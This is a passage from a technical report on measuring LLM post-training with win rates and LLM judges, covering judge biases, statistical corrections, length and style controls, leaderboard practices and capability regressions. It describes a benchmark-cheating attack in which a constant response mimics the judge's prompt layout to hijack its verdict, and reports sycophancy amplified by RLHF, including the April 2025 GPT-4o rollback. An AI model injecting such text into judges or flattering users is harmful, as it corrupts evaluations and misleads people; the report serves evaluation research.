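The best judges have improved a lot since then. Lukassen and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the responses, beyond those that changed when they repeated the prompt. The figures were 37 and 21 per 100 for two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the five models from 2026. Smaller models can still be poor judges. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the share of wins for the first response was 0.2 percentage points away from 50% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 points away with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 points away with Qwen 3 8B. The Qwen model was also the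 most consistent when they repeated prompts, so consistency doesn't show that a judge is fair.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which output a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Using a typical 2026 language model as the judge costs 37 times as much as using a decision model. But all eight decision models had position bias, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order.

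Judging each pair in both orders keeps position bias from favoring either model, but it turns pairs where the verdict changes with the order into ties. If these pairs make up a share $f$ of the total and the new checkpoint wins a share $w$ of the others, the measured win rate is $(1-f)w+f/2$, counting each tie as half a win. The median judge in Norman and colleagues' study changed its verdict on 17% of JudgeBench pairs, which would turn a 60% win rate into 58.3%.

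*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for ranking models. This is reassuring when ranking very different models, but less so when comparing successive checkpoints, which often write similar responses. Developers should report the flip rate along with the win rate.

### Preference for its own text

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers one 25 points higher, but they had too little data to confirm a bias. A raw win rate can't show whether a judge is biased, because the judge may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own response with a separate "gold" judgement of that response's quality.

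*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken this preference. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. *UDA* (2025) found that the bias ranged from −38% to +90% on Arena-Hard, which means some models underrate their own answers.

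The preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and nine of the 12 ratings that Qwen-based models gave one another pointed to a preference within the family. Some of this bias may cancel out when a developer compares two of its own checkpoints, but it is a bigger problem when a developer uses its own model to compare its product with a competitor's. The best check is to add a judge from an unrelated developer and some human votes, and see whether the result stays the same.

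### Sensitivity to the prompt and to irrelevant details

A judge's verdict can depend on how the developer words the prompt. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that judges rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix any faults. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, calculates the average increase in that study as 18.8 percentage points. Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models and found an increase of 5.4 points, which is still as large as many of the regressions a developer would want to detect.

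The length and tone of a response can also affect the judge's choice. Lukassen and colleagues took math and science questions with a clearly better response, then padded a response or rewrote it in an emotional tone. The 2026 judges picked the better response 94% to 98% of the time before the changes and 77% to 84% of the time after them. Some of that drop may be sound judgement, since an angry rewrite can also be less clear. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also found several biases in strong judges. Length and style affect win rates enough to need separate treatment.

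Developers should choose the judge prompt before they see any results, then run a few reworded versions on the same pairs of responses. If the winner changes with the wording, the win rate is not good evidence that either checkpoint is better.

### Problems the judge cannot solve

Judges are least reliable when a wrong answer looks right and they lack the correct one. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 with the default prompt accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements on math questions. Asking it to reason first cut this to six, and giving it a reference answer cut it to three. In at least one case, the wrong answers misled GPT-4 on a problem it could solve alone.

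Current models make similar mistakes on harder problems. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) put errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Their agreement was 0.76 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences in grade more than small ones. On the same measure, none of the models tested reached 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. Of four models whose errors the paper lists in detail, three were too generous, by 1.4 to 2.2 points with a basic prompt.

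Judges do better if they only need to pass or fail a proof. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a reference solution and a sample of 200 expert-graded proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 85.5% of the proofs, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 87.5% at about a hundredth of the price. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%, but the kappas of 0.68 and 0.72 still show substantial agreement.

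Grayzel also tried combining three cheap judges. On the 200 proofs, a majority vote did not beat the best single judge. Requiring all three to pass a proof gave fewer false passes, but it could not catch mistakes that all three missed. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, the experts had failed about one in seven of those that all three judges passed.

Giving the judge a reference answer matters more as problems get harder. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested whether judges could grade a model's use of software tools. When GPT-OSS 120B judged one small model's outputs on easy tasks, it matched a program's verdicts 89.2% of the time with the correct answer in hand and 86.3% without it. On hard tasks, the figures were 77.8% and 69.7%.

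A question based on a false statement can also mislead a judge. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a statement about minimum spanning trees that is only half true. When solvers gave a counterexample, judges took marks away because the solvers had not proved the statement as asked. In another case, judges rewarded invented proofs of a false statement, while human graders gave those proofs zero.

*LemmaBench* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. It takes its problems from recent mathematical research, and the mathematicians who checked its judge found it reliable. This may be because its statements come from published results, so few are false, and because nobody planted errors in the proofs. Newer models may also be better judges, but developers still need to measure that on the problems they use.

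Judges do well on short programs. After correcting the labels, Farrag found that six models asked only for a verdict rejected 3.7% of correct programs and accepted 1.0% of faulty ones. With the original labels and a longer prompt, they had seemed to reject 20.3% of correct programs. That rate was higher partly because the verification code for one benchmark, MBPP, never ran its own assertions. But the good results do not hold for all code. Farrag cites work by Mahmud in which 12 current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs.

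As with human raters, programs should decide correctness wherever they can. Unit tests can check code, answer checkers can check math with a final answer, and proof assistants such as Lean can check formal proofs. Developers have to check these tests too, as the MBPP fault shows. A judge that is wrong 4% of the time cannot establish a two-point drop unless its errors affect both checkpoints equally, and post-training can make the errors unequal by making wrong answers more convincing. Giving the judge the test results is not enough either. Farrag cites work by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts. Developers need experts to grade proofs that no program can check when the judge cannot solve the problem itself.

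### Validating a judge

Developers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a random sample of the response pairs they are testing. The people labeling the pairs don't see the judge's verdicts. Math and code need expert labelers and separate samples, because in a mixed sample good agreement on chat can hide poor agreement on proofs. At least two people should label some of the same pairs to show how much agreement is possible.

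Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench had a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance agreement cannot explain all of it, because 85% agreement on three equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.775. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties. If the kappa includes those pairs, it corresponds to about 65% agreement. Developers should therefore calculate both figures on the same pairs.

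Norman and colleagues recommend five checks:

- Report kappa as the main measure of agreement.
- Swap the positions and report how far the first response's share of wins is from 50%.
- Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature zero, without reusing stored responses.
- Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one about preference and one about correctness.
- If the judge is very consistent, check that its position bias is below 10 points before calling it reliable.

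The fourth check matters because Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Published benchmarks still do not replace a developer's own sample, because a judge can rank 20 very different models correctly and be wrong about two similar checkpoints.

### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

Developers can use the human labels to correct the judge's win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. It needs two numbers. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the new checkpoint when people prefer it. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share on which the judge picks the old checkpoint when people prefer that one. If people's true win rate for the new checkpoint is $\theta$, the judge will report

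$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

The first term counts the real wins that the judge sees, and the second counts the losses that it mistakes for wins. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p-(1-q_0)}{q_1-(1-q_0)}.$$

If both rates equal $a$, the first equation becomes the earlier formula for careless human raters, where errors pull the result toward 50%. Judges' rates are often unequal, and the error can then favor one model.

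Suppose a judge compares two checkpoints on 5,000 prompts and reports a win rate of 60% for the new one. On a further 200 pairs, people prefer each checkpoint 100 times. The judge agrees with 90 of their choices for the new checkpoint but only 70 of their choices for the old one. The corrected win rate, $\hat\theta$, is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{0.60-0.30}{0.90-0.30}=0.50.$$

The apparent ten-point lead is entirely judge error. The formula treats every pair as a win or a loss, so developers have to drop ties first or use Lee and colleagues' extension for more than two categories.

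The uncertainty has to include the 200 human labels as well as the 5,000 judgements. With $n$ judgements, $m_1$ human labels for the new checkpoint, $m_0$ for the old one, and $J=q_1+q_0-1$, the approximate variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right].$$

The standard error here is 4.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 59%. Using only the judge's verdicts would give a very precise but wrong interval of about 59% to 61%.

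$J$, known as Youden's index, is also the denominator of the correction formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) warns against correcting a judge with a low $J$, and against using one model's error rates to correct another model's score. In a case study of biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying the same error rates to both models in such cases can reverse which one appears better.

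For example, suppose two checkpoints each answer half of a set of questions correctly, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.7 for the old checkpoint but 0.6 for the new one, whose wrong answers are more convincing. The judge's scores are then 60% and 65%. If developers correct both scores with the old checkpoint's error rates, they get 50% and 58.3%, which increases the false gain from 5 points to 8.3.

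Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a different mix of questions if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. This assumption is risky after post-training, which changes how the graded model writes. Developers should collect new human labels for each checkpoint they grade, or for each pair they compare.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to reduce their noise. A recent version, PPI++, estimates the win rate as

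$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\left(\hat p_{test}-\hat p_{cal}\right).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the human-labeled win rate on a small random sample, $\hat p_{cal}$ is the judge's win rate on that same sample, and $\hat p_{test}$ is its win rate on the large set of prompts without human labels. If the judge's win rate for the new checkpoint is higher on the large set than on the small sample, the sample probably slightly understates the checkpoint's win rate, so the estimate moves up. A constant bias in the judge appears in both of its win rates and cancels out. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the judge counts, and developers choose it to minimize the variance of the estimate.

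Suppose people give the new checkpoint a 52% win rate on 200 random prompts, while the judge gives it 61% on the same prompts and 60% on 5,000 others. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, which is about right for the judge in the previous example, the estimate is

$$0.52+0.6(0.60-0.61)=0.514.$$

An estimate from the 200 human labels alone would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Adding the judge reduces it to about 2.8 points, equivalent to roughly 310 human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction had a standard error of 4.7 points with the same number of labels, so with this judge it is worse than using the human labels alone. PPI++ also did better in Fiedler's simulations when judges were poor, although it normally needs new human labels for each model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers another method, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let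 them vary between kinds of output.

### The constant-output experiment

Corrections account for a judge's ordinary mistakes, not for deliberate attempts to exploit it. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested such attempts using "null models" that returned the same irrelevant text for every prompt. Responses that only asked for a high rating won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0.

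They then wrote a response that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. It appeared to end the real comparison and start a new one, with an instruction to output nothing and two empty responses. The judge, GPT-4, treated the empty responses as equal and picked the first, which the fake layout had assigned to the null model. The text also worked when the benchmark swapped the order of the responses, so running both orders would not have exposed it.

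This response achieved a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Zheng, Pang and colleagues raised that to 86.5% by searching for a prefix to add to it, using only public prompts from another dataset. The best verified model at the time had a win rate of 57.5%. The same method scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

Benchmark makers had already introduced controls for length and style, but neither prevents this attack. The length control even raised the null model's win rate, which was 76.9% without the adjustment for its short output. Zheng, Pang and colleagues called for benchmarks to add protection against cheating. Two easy precautions are to read some of the winning responses and to include a constant-output model in every evaluation. If the constant-output model wins more than a few comparisons, something is wrong with the judge or its prompt.

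### When the judge also supplied the training preferences

Many developers use a judge model to choose the preferred responses for preference optimization. The new model learns the judge's preferences, including its mistakes. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) notes that a judge's biases may pass into models trained on its labels. If the same judge then measures the win rate, it will favor the new checkpoint for those biases, and the score can rise even if people see no improvement.

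*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls this a circular test and also warns against using other judges from the same family. It recommends an unrelated judge, human labels kept out of training, or a result that a program can verify. Ospanov and colleagues took a similar precaution by leaving Claude Opus 4.6 out of the models they tested as graders, because they had used it to write the flawed proofs.

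Developers can check whether a gain is specific to the training judge by measuring the win rate with both that judge and an unrelated one. If the win rate is 65% with the training judge and 54% with the other, much of the gain is probably specific to the training judge. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because different judges can share biases. When Lukassen and colleagues added irrelevant details to responses, the verdicts of language models and typed decision models changed on much the same prompts. Chat evaluations therefore still need a sample of human labels, and tests that a program can run are the better check for math and code.

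## What raises a win rate without making answers better

A win rate measures how often raters prefer a model's responses, so it reflects quality only as far as raters notice it. Raters also respond to traits they can see at a glance, such as a response's length, its layout, or whether it agrees with them. Training a model to win comparisons therefore encourages these traits along with any quality raters notice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* connects this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

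### How training magnifies a small preference

Preference optimization can turn a slight taste among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose two responses are equally good, but raters pick the longer one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits those votes with the Bradley–Terry formula will score the longer response higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)\approx0.20$. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ has a known optimum:

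$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before this training and $r$ is the reward. If the original model was equally likely to write either response, the odds of the longer one become $e^{0.20/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is about 7.4 to 1, so the model writes the longer response 88% of the time. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, it would almost always write the longer one. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, but it still moves in this direction, even though the longer response is no better. DPO has the same optimum, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem.

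### Length

AlpacaEval originally randomized the order of responses but did not control for their length, partly because people, like the automated judge, had preferred longer ones. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could exploit this. They gave GPT-4 Turbo different prompts and compared the results with its own standard responses, which have a win rate of 50% by definition. Without any change to the model's weights, telling it to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

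Their correction uses a logistic regression to predict the judge's verdict on prompt $x$:

$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

- $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the general strength of model $m$ relative to the baseline $b$.
- $\phi$ measures how much the verdicts depend on the difference in length, $\ell_m-\ell_b$. Dividing by $s$, the standard deviation of that difference, puts it on a common scale. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long response even longer has little effect.
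- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and $\psi$ allows that difficulty to affect the two models differently.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the prompts. This estimates what the win rate would be if the two models' responses were equally long. For example, suppose a model is exactly as strong as the baseline, $\phi$ is 1, and the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the difficulty term, the model's predicted chance of winning is 68% before the correction and 50% after it.

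The correction changed the order of the leaderboard in March 2024:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |

The Snorkel model, an open model trained with DPO, led Claude 3 Opus by about six points before the correction and trailed it by about ten afterwards. GPT-4 rose 20 places to tie with the Snorkel model. The correlation between the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rankings increased from 0.94 to 0.98, but they had only 38 models in common, so the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

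The correction is incomplete. With it, asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its win rate by only 1.6 points, but Claude 2.1's win rate still ranged from 18.2% with concise answers to 30.3% with verbose ones. A developer can also exploit the correction by cutting weak responses down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's responses, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large values of $\phi$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

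*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out another weakness of the regression, which can only estimate the effect of length if a model gives both long and short responses. If a model's responses are always longer than the baseline's, the corrected win rate is an extrapolation. Prompting the model for shorter responses would supply the missing data.

### Formatting and tone

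Chatbot Arena has a similar correction for human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, adds measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\!\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\right),\qquad z_k\propto\frac{f_{A,k}-f_{B,k}}{f_{A,k}+f_{B,k}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, and each $f_k$ is the number of tokens, headers, bold phrases or lists in one response. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. The coefficients $\gamma_k$ capture the effect of style, and LMSYS ranks the models by their strengths with that effect removed.

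Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each measure to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, then between equal models a response one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists seems to come from the length of the responses that contain them.

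The correction didn't change the top model, but it separated three models that had been tied for sixth place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth, while GPT-4o mini fell to eleventh and Grok-2 mini to eighteenth.

Voters also like a cheerful tone. Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of responses in Arena votes in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, while emojis had almost no effect. When they controlled for tone as well as formatting, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

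Style affects votes differently from task to task, so developers should refit the style correction for each kind of prompt. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that in August 2025 the site returned to uncorrected scores for its search ranking because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 the site added terms for other biases, including an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

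### Are longer answers better?

Longer answers are sometimes better. LMSYS gives the example of reasoning questions, where writing out the steps makes a response longer and may also improve it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that, on factual and medical questions, each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. If a model wins because it explains more, correcting for length removes some of the credit it deserves.

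The reply is that the correction does not penalize length itself, so a long-winded model with better content should still win at equal length. But neither regression can separate padding from useful detail, because both use only the verdicts and the counts. Even the GPT-4 Turbo test does not settle the question, since the detailed responses may have served some users better.

LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials, which would be the best solution. A developer could show raters either the full response or a shortened version with the same content. Until then, it makes sense to report the win rate both with and without the length correction. If a new checkpoint gains eight points before the correction and one point after it, most of the gain depends on length. Someone then needs to read the responses to see whether the extra text is useful. For math and code, a program can check whether the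 longer answers are correct more often.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it to the same process that makes responses longer. If raters slightly favor responses that share the user's opinion, the reward model learns to give agreement higher scores, and optimizing for those scores makes the language model agree more.

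Sycophancy's effect on a win rate is hard to remove with statistical regression. A program can count words and headers, but whether a model should have agreed with the user depends on whether the user was right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* instead proposes changing post-training so that it doesn't increase agreement with the user, while keeping the model as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary post-training would produce.

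Who votes probably matters too. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. A sycophantic response is meant to please that person, and Arena votes and thumbs-up ratings both come from users judging responses to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

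ChatGPT users saw the result of such a signal in April 2025. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each combining many changes that it had tested separately. The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward during reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down ratings.

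Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made sycophancy worse, because users can favor agreeable responses. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made it worse.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover math, coding and chat among other things, generally looked as good as its A/B results. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Expert testers felt that something was slightly off and had concerns about tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on its test results over the testers' impressions.

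OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

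OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch even if A/B results are good and the only evidence of a problem is an indirect measure or testers' judgement. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some models before launch.

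Lambert thinks that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the model was too easy to over-optimize. That is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish measurements of each change separately, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### Training for warmth

The GPT-4o update changed many things at once, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues set out to change only the warmth of the responses. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train five models on the rewritten responses: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

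They tested the original and warm versions on 500 questions from each of three sets and 125 from a fourth, scoring the answers with GPT-4o and checking those scores against human labels. The warm versions made more errors on every set:

| Test | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 8.4 |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | 5.4 |
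| TriviaQA (general facts) | 4.9 |

On plain questions, error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, from original rates of between 4% and 35%. That average is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

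Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether any fine-tuning would do the same damage by training three of the models on a cold, direct rewrite of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from three points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Warm responses were shorter on average (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Asking models to be warm in a system prompt also caused errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

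Standard tests missed almost all of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on MMLU, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Neither test includes users who are sad or mistaken.

The experiment shows that training a model to adopt a style can introduce errors even when nobody intends to change the content. It used SFT, so it does not show that optimizing for votes causes these errors. But Arena voters favor a positive tone, so training on votes like theirs would tend to push a model toward that style. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, but they have not shown that this preserves accuracy.

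### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can also raise its arena ranking by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one with the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the month before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard.

Choosing the highest score favors luck. If $N$ versions are equally good and their measured scores vary by chance, then

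$$E[\max(\hat\beta_1,\ldots,\hat\beta_N)]>E[\hat\beta_1].$$

If identical models are scored with normally distributed errors, the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, and the best of 27 is about 2.0 too high. With 3,000 votes per version against evenly matched opponents, a standard error is about 6 Elo points, so the best of 27 versions would look about 13 points better than it is.

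The size of the effect is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. It puts the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the result of the calculation above, so LMArena has the better argument about the effect of luck alone.

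The critics also submitted the same checkpoint of their Aya Vision 8B model to LMArena twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the difference is noise because the confidence intervals overlap, but a developer who can publish the higher score still gains four places. Two different versions of the 32B model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

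LMArena argued that finding a developer's best model is useful, and that the selection bias vanishes as new votes come in. New votes remove luck but not an advantage in length or tone, because new voters have the same tastes. For example, LMArena said that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). That version fell in the ranking when Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for style and tone.

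The critics also believed that only some companies knew they could test many variants, while LMArena said that any company could do so if the site had capacity. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, still allows several private variants and shares their results only with the developer. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. If a company releases a different model from the one it tested under the early-release rules, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena has not adopted the critics' proposal to publish every score.

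Access to arena prompts may also raise a win rate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes three versions of a 7B model, fine-tuned on data with 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations. Their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, while their MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on similar prompts can therefore double a win rate with no gain in general knowledge. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses a model as judge, so the result does not show that human votes would change as much.

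### What a controlled win rate establishes

Suppose a new checkpoint still wins 55% of comparisons on prompts that were not used to select it, after a correction for length and formatting. The developer then knows that these raters prefer something about its responses other than length and formatting. For a request such as rewriting a letter, that is close to what the developer wants to know, because the user's opinion is a large part of quality.

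A corrected win rate is much weaker evidence about facts, math and code. The correction adjusts only for what someone thought to measure, and it cannot help raters notice an error. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of judge models did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Alibaba's Qwen3 improved on Arena-Hard during training stages in which it got worse at competition math and coding.

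Since June 2026, Arena has ranked models that act as agents by what happens during real tasks, such as how often users download the resulting files or ask the model to try again, and not by votes alone. These measures can have gaps too. Until September, Arena's steerability score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score well.

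## Building a regression suite for untrained capabilities

Besides math and code, developers need to test abilities that seem unrelated to the training, because standard benchmark scores can hold steady while another ability gets much worse. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a mix of legal and general data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. The training barely affected its legal work, and none of the three versions they trained with different methods changed by as much as 1% on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks.

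### How CapTrack works

CapTrack is a set of tests for what a model loses in post-training. It uses 28 existing benchmarks, and Thede and colleagues put its size at about 19,300 samples. Their table of benchmarks adds up to only 14,541, so the larger figure probably counts reworded and reformatted copies of some questions. The tests fall into three groups:

- What a model can do: knowledge, math, coding, reasoning, using a supplied text, and keeping those abilities when the wording or the language changes.
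- What it does by default: whether it answers or refuses, how much information it gives, and how long and heavily formatted its responses are.
- How it executes instructions: exact constraints, output formats such as JSON, tool use, long conversations, long documents and citations.

The groups separate failures that a single score would combine. For example, a model may still solve a school math problem but no longer return valid JSON. To separate these failures, Thede and colleagues gave models some of the same questions with and without a required format.

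The study tested seven open models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their developers had already post-trained all seven, so the study covers the common case of a company adapting a finished model to its own field. Each model went through SFT on 60,000 examples, DPO on 126,000 preference pairs, or SFT followed by DPO. Half of the SFT data and 40% of the preference data came from the chosen field, law or medicine.

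CapTrack reports each result as a percentage change from the starting model. A loss of under 1% counts as none, 1% to 5% as minor, 5% to 10% as moderate, 10% to 20% as major, and more than 20% as catastrophic. On this scale, the same drop in points looks worse for a model that starts with a lower score. A fall from 90 to 85 is a moderate loss of 5.6%, while a fall from 30 to 25 is a major loss of 16.7%. Developers who use these bands should report the original scores too.

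### What the models lost

SFT did the most damage. These are the average losses for each family after SFT on the legal data, where Thede and colleagues give a figure:

| Group | Capability | Loss after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Can do | Knowledge and skills | Gemma 11.3%, Llama 4.3% |
| Can do | Reasoning | Llama 8.2% |
| Can do | Other languages | Llama 29.4% |
| By default | Responding to incomplete requests | Gemma 54.9%, Llama 17.5% |
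| By default | Length of responses | Gemma 39.3%, Llama 35.8%, Qwen 3.4% |
| Execution | Following instructions | Llama 13.5%, Gemma 2.9%, Qwen 2.1% |
| Execution | Consistency over several turns | Llama 16.6%, Gemma 10.2% |

Math and code accounted for most of the loss in knowledge and skills. Running DPO after SFT recovered some of the loss in math, but its effect on code was less consistent. The Qwen models kept their knowledge and skills but did badly in other languages.

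The losses in math, code and other languages are more worrying than the largest numbers in the table. Shorter responses may be an improvement, since raters tend to reward length for its own sake. The incomplete requests came from cutting off the last 100 tokens of a prompt, which removed the question. CapTrack counts a refusal as a failure, but a model that declines to answer when the question is missing may be behaving sensibly.

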